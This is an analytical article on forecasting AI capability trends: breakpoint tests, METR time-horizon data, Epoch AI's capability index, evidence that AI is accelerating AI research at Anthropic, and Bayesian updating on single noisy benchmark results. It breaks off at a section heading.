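The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, a repeated backtest like the one by Pimpale and colleagues, but with only one model added at a time. For the capability index, the first window ended in June 2024. They decided in advance to rank the curves by average error over the six months after each window. Predicting only the next model would hardly test forecasting, and predicting much further ahead would leave few windows to average.

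The researchers also checked whether the ranking depended on a few models. They removed one data point at a time, or a continuous tenth at a time for versions of the data with a value for every day, and ranked the curves again. They included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns in a set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, without the guarantees of a formal statistical test.

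The researchers found strong evidence that progress on the capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best predictions across the three measures, and showed both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. However, some of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure alone, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

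WeirdML V2 showed no break, and the global line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained their models for the benchmark's restricted setting. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change, and the result is only weak evidence against a general speed-up.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI refitted separate trend lines on its index for 10 frontier models without reasoning training and 13 with it. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for conventional models was at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models was at 137.3. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the conventional models' pace of 6 points a year. Because the reasoning line rises faster, at 14 points a year, the gap had grown to more than 8 points by the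 end of February 2025.

Epoch AI also calculated a range around each line that should contain the next frontier model's score 90% of the time. The two ranges overlapped widely when o1-preview was released and didn't separate until February 2025. A single model released in those first five months could therefore have fit either line, even though the lines were drawn with two further years of data.

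### When did the change begin?

The April 2024 bend in the index appears too early for reasoning models to have caused it. LessWrong's analysis of METR's data finds an even earlier bend, in February or March 2024, while Epoch AI's analysis of older METR data finds one in October.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the shape of the curve. A bent line cannot represent a jump, so if scores jump and then climb faster, it can only reach the higher level by steepening too early. For example, if Epoch AI's steep line for reasoning models is extended backwards, it meets the separate line for conventional models in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bent line fitted to scores that followed those two lines exactly would therefore tend to bend well before September.

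But conventional models also seem to have sped up. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scores 126.5. Over the following year the best conventional score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. A single line with a slope of 6 points a year averages a flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the flat year may be partly an error, but the fast year is hard to attribute to error. Some of the acceleration therefore appeared in models that Epoch AI classed as conventional, which weakens the case for attributing all of it to reasoning models.

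That classification is rough. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as conventional, except seven that it listed by name, and every later model as a reasoning model. Developers do not disclose all their training methods, and a commenter on LessWrong suspects that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, officially a conventional model, owed its programming skill to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI acknowledges that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so a curve through the scores cannot show how much each contributed. A forecaster can use the faster slope without knowing its cause, but has less reason to expect it to last.

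### How often do such tests give false alarms?

Ho and colleagues tested an early-warning version of the single-breakpoint method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. Their program looked for the best break date and raised an alarm if the slope after it was steep enough compared with the slope before. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

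The program also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of the data sets with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If progress sped up in 20 of 100 periods, a program that caught all 20 would still raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for a closer look. On the real scores, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their alarm threshold of 2.

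Ho and colleagues also note that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break. In that case, a program that looks for one sharp bend would report a single date for a change that happened over time.

Searching for the date is one reason for false alarms. The usual test for a break, the Chow test, compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date:

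*F* = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(*n* − 4)]

RSS₁ is the squared error of the single line and RSS₂ is the combined squared error of the two lines. A large *F* means that two lines fit the data much better than one. If the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data, standard tables show how often chance would produce an *F* that large. If a program tries every date and reports the largest *F*, chance produces large values much more often. To correct for this, the forecaster can run the same search on many artificial data sets that have no break in the trend and count how often it finds an *F* at least as large.

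*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a Chow test to look for a change in trend, at an unknown date, in results from eight AI research tasks. In each task, the model under test designs experiments and another model, the same in every run, carries them out. The researchers measured how many times more computing time the best human expert needed than the tested model did to reach the same score. This ratio had doubled every 14 months until 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled every 3 months since. A break this clear was very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.001). The confidence interval on the new doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, includes the uncertainty about when the change happened, because the researchers repeated the search for the date in every resampled data set.

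The same runs show no significant break (*p* = 0.12) when the researchers compare only final scores with the expert's. By that measure, models' results relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both findings can be correct because scores on research problems often rise quickly at first and then level off. If an expert makes little progress in the second half of the available time, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time, so a small gain in quality looks like a large saving in computing time. Over a year, the faster trend implies a 16-fold improvement and the slower one less than a doubling, so a forecaster has to decide which quantity matters before looking for a break.

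Epoch AI's cross-validation guards against some false alarms because it tests each prediction on later models, but it can't remove all hindsight. The researchers wrote their list of curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived and roughly when. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had no reason to include a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### How much can so few models show?

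According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's first hint of a faster trend in 2024 was speculative because it rested on only six data points. The January 2026 update strengthened the evidence but still covered only 14 models, 11 of which had set a record when they came out. The update's new tasks also made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raising those for recent models. On the old tasks, horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days instead of 89, which would move the forecast date for a one-month horizon from February to May 2027.

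A single new model rarely settles the question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the slow trend predicts 6.9 hours for that date and the fast one 9.4 hours. METR measured 12 hours, above both. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did so well on a few machine learning problems. That is close to the slow trend's prediction, so whether Opus 4.6 supports the faster trend depends on a handful of tasks. The post also describes correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, so both predictions may be somewhat high.

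With so little data, very different curves can fit equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a reanalysis of the individual task results up to GPT-5.2 that tried four shapes for the growth of the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, two upward curves, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but the levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others all eventually did. Including the older models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves could fit well. The kink supports a change of pace around 2024 but gives little help in choosing a curve for later years.

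*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) goes further and explains the same rise with two S-curves, one for the ability of the underlying models and one for reasoning. According to the paper, the first curve had begun to flatten just after o1-preview appeared, and the second will soon do the same. The two curves fit the data better than METR's exponential trend, but the paper concedes that the comparison isn't rigorous, because its model has more constants. It also measures the fit on the same data used to estimate those constants, without using the BIC or cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

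### Could release schedules or the choice of tasks explain it?

Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster even if research hasn't sped up. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 10 points a year. With yearly releases, the best public model is on average 5 points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, the average lag is less than half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds more than 4 points of apparent progress to the public record.

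Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways. In the standard version, each point is a model that beat all earlier ones. Another version includes only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two have a value for every day. One repeats the latest record until a new one is set, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version removes most of the effect in the example, because it treats progress between records as steady rather than as a standstill followed by a leap. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions, so the release schedule probably doesn't explain the acceleration.

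The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. They also overlap; the difficult FrontierMath problems, for example, count towards both the mathematics index and the capability index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that a shared measurement flaw explains the acceleration in both the capability index and the time horizon.

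The pace of progress differs between subjects even when models must answer without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the doubling time for these models' time horizons ranges from 246 days in mathematics and science to 387 days in language and reasoning tasks. At those rates, five doublings would take 3.4 years in the first group and 5.3 years in the second. The faster trend since 2024 is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasts of programming and mathematics. For work whose quality a computer can't easily check, a forecaster would need a separate series of scores, and few of those go back far enough to show a break.

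## Will a faster trend last?

If progress sped up around 2024, how far a forecaster should extend the faster trend depends on the cause. Some causes run out, such as a technique that developers have almost finished scaling up. Others could strengthen as models improve, such as the help that AI systems give AI researchers.

The cause matters little for the next few months and a great deal for later years. As an illustration, take METR's time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and let it double every 88.6 days, the pace since 2024, until the end of 2026. It would then be about 124 hours. The dates on which it would reach one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours) depend on what happens next:

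| Pace from January 2027 | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast (doubling every 44.3 days) | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| Unchanged (88.6 days) | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| Back to the average since 2019 (196.5 days) | March 2027 | February 2029 |
| No further growth | Never | Never |

The dates for a one-month horizon are within ten weeks of each other as long as growth continues, but those for a one-year horizon are up to 20 months apart.

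### What a new technique is worth

Forecasters can use compute-equivalent gain to compare a new technique with scaling up the old one. The gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model built the old way to improve as much. If a model that uses the new technique performs as well as a conventional model trained with ten times as much compute, the gain is 10.

The S-curve for a single benchmark shows what such a gain does to a forecast. A technique with a gain of *c* makes a model with training compute *C* perform as if it had *c* times as much:

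*y* = σ(*a* ln(*cC*) + *b*) = σ(*a* ln *C* + *b* + *a* ln *c*)

The slope *a* is unchanged and the only new term, *a* ln *c*, is a constant, so the technique causes a level shift. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, every milestone arrives ln *c*/ln *g* years earlier. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. With *g* = 4, a tenfold gain brings each milestone forward by about 1.7 years.

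That holds only while *c* stays fixed. If developers keep refining the technique or spend more on it, *c* rises and capability climbs faster. When *c* stops rising, the slope returns to its old value, though the level stays higher. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, which fits a gain that started large and kept growing. A technique could also steepen the trend permanently if it helped large models more than small ones. If the gain were proportional to *C*ᵖ, for example, the slope would become *a*(1 + *p*).

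Reasoning training has no single compute-equivalent gain, because it helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the training compute triples a conventional model's odds of success on every benchmark. Then o1's advantage over GPT-4o would match the gain from about 1,000 times the compute on AIME, 12 times on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 times on MMLU. A forecaster who knew only the AIME result would raise the forecasts for the other two benchmarks far too much.

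### Reinforcement learning had room to grow

Limits on computing budgets may make the faster pace temporary. When developers began training models to reason, reinforcement learning took only a small share of their training compute, so they could multiply that share many times without spending much more in total. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. No company can multiply its whole budget by ten every few months, so once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the total.

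The time this takes is easy to calculate. If reinforcement learning starts with a share *s* of training compute and grows by a factor of *r* each year, while the total grows by a factor of *g*, its share reaches a limit *L* after

ln(*L*/*s*)/ln(*r*/*g*) years

If the starting share is 1%, *r* = 40 and *g* = 4 (invented but plausible numbers), the share grows tenfold each year. It would reach 10% after one year and use up the whole budget after two. Starting from 0.1% would add only one more year. Because o1's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the compute for reinforcement learning, the yearly gain from increasing that compute is proportional to ln *r*. When *r* falls from 40 to 4, that gain shrinks by 62%.

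In early 2026, a post on LessWrong predicted, on this reasoning, that growth in METR's time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to one doubling every seven months. The gains from the fast period would remain. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months doubles almost seven times, compared with about 3.4 times on the old trend. It ends up roughly ten times as long as it would have on that trend, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old pace. The forecaster would therefore return to the old slope but move every distant date two years earlier.

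The extra progress came without faster growth in computing costs. This part of the argument counts against its own prediction, because it suggests that companies can find techniques that add years of progress for a fraction of their training budgets. A forecaster who returns to the seven-month doubling time has to assume that companies won't soon find another such technique.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees another limit in the cost of inference compute. If longer reasoning produced most of the recent gains, progress should slow as costs rise. Ord has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. But the price of a fixed level of ability has been falling by perhaps 90% a year. At that rate, a task that needs ten times as much work from the model next year would cost the same as it does today, so the limit would apply only to models whose compute use grew more than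 tenfold a year.

Some readers of METR's charts thought the slowdown had begun by late 2026, because the 80% time horizons rose steeply up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. Epoch AI's index gives little support for this. With data to September 2026, its estimate of the faster slope was 14 points a year, only slightly lower than before. But the LessWrong argument allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, and a line fitted to two years of scores would be slow to show one.

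### A plateau after two S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper that explains METR's trend with two S-curves, predicts something more drastic than a return to the old pace. It gives the time horizon *h* of a model released on date *d* as

*h* = *γ*₁ · *B*(*d*) · [1 + *γ*₂ · *R*(*d*)]

*B* is the ability of the underlying model and *R* is the quality of its reasoning training. Both are logistic functions of the release date, and *R* is zero for conventional models. The two are multiplied because reasoning training can achieve much more with a strong model than with a weak one.

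Multiplication also explains how growth that is about to end can look exponential. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. If several such curves are multiplied together and level off one after another, the product keeps growing until the last of them passes its midpoint. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over as those gains faded. Growth would then continue only if another technique of similar value appeared. According to the paper, the time-horizon data can't show whether one will.

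The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the underlying models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. These dates imply a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. After June 2026, *R* can at most double, and *B*, which is already past its midpoint, has less than a doubling left. The horizon therefore can't reach four times its June 2026 value. METR's original trend, extended from o3, gives a little over 7 hours for that month. The paper's two forecasts stay close until early July, so its ceiling would be below 30 hours, less than a fifth of a working month.

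The paper supports this with the fit of several curves to the 15 models that set records up to November 2025. Since METR measures horizons in minutes, the square root of each error gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves, multiplied | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential trend | 340 | 18 minutes |
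| Two flexible curves (splines), multiplied | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponential curves, multiplied | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors make the exponential trend look worse than it is, because they are squared and measured in minutes, so they depend almost entirely on the newest models. METR fitted the trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a 10% miss the same for every model. In minutes, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes. Estimating GPT-2's two-second horizon at 20 seconds is a tenfold error, but a miss of 0.3 minutes. After squaring, the first miss counts 1,600 times as much. The single S-curve does best partly because the researchers chose its constants to minimise this error, and the paper calls the comparison unfair.

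The model with two S-curves also has six constants, and the exponential trend has two. In a rough calculation of the Bayesian information criterion for 15 AI models, where lower is better, the better fit lowers the criterion by 7.7, but the four extra constants raise it by 10.8. The exponential trend therefore scores slightly better, although the criterion isn't strictly valid for curves fitted in such different ways.

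The single S-curve fitted best but failed almost at once. Its midpoint is 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, which had a horizon of roughly 3 hours. The curve's ceiling is twice its horizon at the midpoint, or between about 4 and 6 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the paper. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours on all tasks and about 7 hours without the public ones. Both estimates are above the ceiling, though the margin of error is wide and METR had changed its tasks.

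Opus 4.6 was also above the two-curve model's forecast for early 2026, though still below that model's ceiling. The two-curve model and the exponential trend diverge after July 2026, so results from after that date are a better test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence from that period. It includes three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With these models included, Anthropic's scores were rising faster than before, with no sign of levelling off. The scores are from a capability index, not METR's time horizon, but the two measures have generally risen together.

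### When AI helps to build AI

METR did the assessment to find out whether AI systems were speeding up AI research. If they are, a faster trend could speed up further, because each generation of models would help researchers build the next one sooner.

Whether a faster trend lasts depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI makes research *f* times as fast, but the next generation takes *k* times as much work. If one generation takes a year, the next takes *k*/*f* years, the one after that (*k*/*f*)² years, and so on. With *f* = 2 and no increase in difficulty, the waits are 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years. If *k* equals *f*, the pace stays constant. If *k* is larger than *f*, progress slows even though AI does more of the work. So one measured doubling of the pace doesn't show that further doublings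 will follow.

METR's staff had expected little acceleration. They thought that, with diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more compute, acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, they examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff numbers and surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. It also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, but METR could say when its conclusions depended on what Anthropic had removed.

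The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's broader estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on unpublished evidence. It covers only well-specified tasks and compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025.

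METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but considers this figure very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the speed added to the old pace. If the pace has doubled, AI use accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. With the same share, AI use would contribute 0.24 if the pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 if it had tripled.

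### How strong is the evidence that AI caused it?

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes some of the evidence that METR could publish. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, and one said colleagues found promising directions by having Claude try ten ideas at once. The faster trend also begins around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR argues that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

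The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. AI may have since become the main cause, but the index scores show only that the pace stayed high, not whether or when its main cause changed.

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work, and a company can't progress 12 times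 as fast if its researchers still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, although others at METR disagree. Eight times the code can mean far less than eight times the research. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code only doubles it. Kwa's conclusion also depends on the new code being as useful, line for line, as the old. If half of the new code were padding, research output would grow by a factor of only 1.6 under the cube-root rule.

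Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public report. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to achieve it.

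Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that its products are improving ever faster could help it attract investors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned the report and that it appeared shortly before a stock market launch at which the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic by finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. This suggests that METR's judgement was independent, but outsiders still can't check the 80% estimate.

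### A jump, a catch-up or more money

Three other explanations would each lead to a different forecast. One is that the index scores contain a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a gain of this kind. Rodriguez reports that Ord allowed for this gain and calculated that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the scores well.

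On Anthropic's index the current slope is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. The wait for a milestone 40 points above today's best score would be:

| Pace relative to the old trend | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 31 months |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 22 months |
| 1.63 (dprkay) | 19 months |
| 1.9 (METR) | 17 months |

Even Ord's reading brings the milestone forward by nine months, and using METR's figure instead changes the date by less than six months. The disagreement matters more for identifying the cause of the acceleration, because if the jump came from a larger training run, AI help explains less of the acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.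 That may well be true, but outsiders can't use that evidence to choose between the slopes.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other developers' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Catch-up growth ends when a company reaches the leaders, so a forecast for the whole frontier should use a smaller factor than 1.9. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the public frontier fits this view, though fitting one line to two years of scores could hide a recent acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

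Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports an objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It reasons that compute that multiplies by the same factor every year produces a steady pace, and only a rise in that factor would make progress faster.

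This answers only part of the objection, because companies also buy compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that help their researchers. If Claude contributes more because Anthropic can afford to run many more copies of it, then both AI and spending caused the acceleration, and the faster pace will last only while spending can keep up. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and Todd asks whether that can continue once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

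METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version. A forecaster who trusts METR's judgement has some reason to use the faster pace in forecasts up to late 2027, but the finding gives no reason to prefer it to the old pace for later dates.

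## How far should one new model move a forecast?

When a new model scores above the trend set by earlier models, the score and the trend each give an inexact estimate of its capability. Bayesian updating combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one, so a single noisy score should usually move a forecast by much less than the gap between the score and the trend.

### Weighing a new result against the trend

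Before seeing the result, the forecaster writes down where the trend puts the new model, *x*₀, and a standard deviation for that expectation, σ₀. Together these make up the prior. The benchmark then gives a measurement, *x*₁, with its own standard deviation, σ₁. If both errors are roughly bell-shaped, the best combined estimate is

estimate = (*x*₀/σ₀² + *x*₁/σ₁²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

Each value counts in inverse proportion to its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Rearranging the formula shows how far the result moves the forecast:

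estimate = *x*₀ + *w*(*x*₁ − *x*₀), where *w* = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²)

The forecast relies almost entirely on the trend when *w* is close to 0 and almost entirely on the new result when *w* is close to 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because METR's measurement was well above the trend and very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in January that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes and that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the trend implies a horizon of 320 × 2^(73/131), or about 471 minutes (7.9 hours). METR measured about 12 hours, and Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

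Errors in time horizons are easier to handle as factors than as minutes. The calculation therefore uses logarithms to base 2, on which one unit is one doubling:

- The prior is log₂ 471 = 8.88. Assume that its standard deviation is half a doubling.
- The measurement is log₂ 720 = 9.49. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.72 doublings, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.95 doublings.
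- The weight of the measurement is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.95²) = 0.22.
- The estimate is 8.88 + 0.22 × (9.49 − 8.88) = 9.01, or about 8.6 hours.

A measurement four hours above the trend thus raises the estimate by only 45 minutes. If the pace stays the same, the forecast dates for later milestones move 17 days earlier. They would move 80 days earlier if the forecaster accepted the 12-hour measurement without adjustment.

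The half doubling is an assumption, but a reasonable one. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings for the starting point alone. The older models on the trend line reduce that uncertainty, and ordinary differences between one model and the next add to it. With a looser prior or a tighter measurement, the new result would count for more:

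| Standard deviation of the prior, in doublings | Estimate if the measurement's is 0.95 (as for Opus 4.6) | Estimate if it is 0.5 | Estimate if it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.1 hours | 8.5 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 8.6 hours | 9.7 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 1 | 9.8 hours | 11.0 hours | 11.7 hours |

METR's interval also extends further above 12 hours (2.5 doublings) than below (1.3 doublings). The prior is below 12 hours, where the measurement is more precise. Using a standard deviation based on that side alone (0.64 doublings) raises the main estimate from 8.6 to 9.2 hours.

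The choice of trend matters more than the new measurement. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024, the prior for Opus 4.6 is 9.4 hours and the updated estimate is 9.9. Switching trends changes the estimate by 1.3 hours, compared with the 45 minutes that the new measurement added. The measurement doesn't help much in choosing between the trends. A reading of 12 hours is only 1.1 times as probable under the faster trend, so a forecaster who gave the two trends even odds should now give the faster one a 53% probability.

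The starting value may also be too high. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes before March 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. If the correction lowers Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the trend predicts 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6, and the updated estimate is 7.2 hours. A forecaster can check this by starting from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. Lee puts its horizon at half of Opus 4.6's, or about 6 hours. The trend from there predicts 8.1 hours for Opus 4.6, close to the original prediction.

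One model is even weaker evidence about the pace of progress than about its level. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew by 1.2 doublings in 73 days, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But if the errors on the two horizons are independent, the error in that gain has a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings, nearly as large as the gain itself. METR ran both models on the same tasks, so some of the error cancels, but how much is unclear. Two weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, one of the time-horizon study's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

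More results above the trend line would justify a larger change to the forecast. If measurement errors were independent, it would take four measurements as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 to outweigh the prior. In practice it would take more, because results from a single set of tasks share some of their errors.

### Why record scores tend to fall back

The formula assumes that a measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. That isn't true when a forecaster picks a model because it set a record. A measured score is the true value plus an error, and the model with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had an error that raised its score.

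Suppose five companies release equally capable models with a true horizon of 10 hours, and each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, the highest of the five measurements will be 0.58 doublings too high, or about 15 hours instead of 10. With a doubling time of 131 days, this makes the frontier look 76 days further along than it is. Retesting the top model on fresh tasks would typically give a horizon of about 10 hours.

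Frontier trend lines often include only models that beat all earlier ones, so they keep the lucky results and drop many of the unlucky ones. A lucky record is also harder to beat. Slightly better models may score below it and never enter the series, so progress appears to stop until a model beats the record.

This selection effect doesn't necessarily change the slope of the trend. If luck inflates every record by the same factor, the whole line shifts upwards and the doubling time stays the same. The slope becomes too steep if the errors grow over time. METR's intervals imply a standard deviation of about half a doubling for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but nearly a whole doubling for Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Luck could therefore have inflated the latest record most, and that record strongly affects the slope of a fitted line because it is the last point.

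For its January 2026 update, METR retested several former record-holders on a larger set of tasks. If luck had been the main influence on the old figures, most of them should have fallen. Instead, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, o3's by 29%, Opus 4.5's by 11% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%. Only the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell, by 35% and 57%. This is a partial check, because METR kept most of the old tasks, so some of the old luck may remain in the new figures. METR also thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Even so, the choice of tasks seems to have affected these models' figures more than the selection effect did.

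A similar effect applies to the tasks. A task can end up among the longest because the people METR timed were unusually slow on it, so the longest tasks are probably easier than their recorded times imply. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that where researchers had to estimate the length themselves, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. The estimated horizon of a model that solves the longest tasks may therefore be too long.

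To estimate how much noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, a METR researcher added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6 hours. That is slightly below the 7.9 hours the trend predicted, which removes the reason for updating, although the same adjustment might also lower the starting value for Opus 4.5. The result is very rough, because adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

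A forecaster can limit the selection effect by deciding in advance which models to count, such as each company's main numbered releases, and counting them whether or not they set a record. The updating formula also helps, because it moves every reading back towards the trend. But it moves them by the right amount only if σ₁ covers all the important errors, and METR's intervals leave out the noise in task lengths.

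### Claude Mythos Preview

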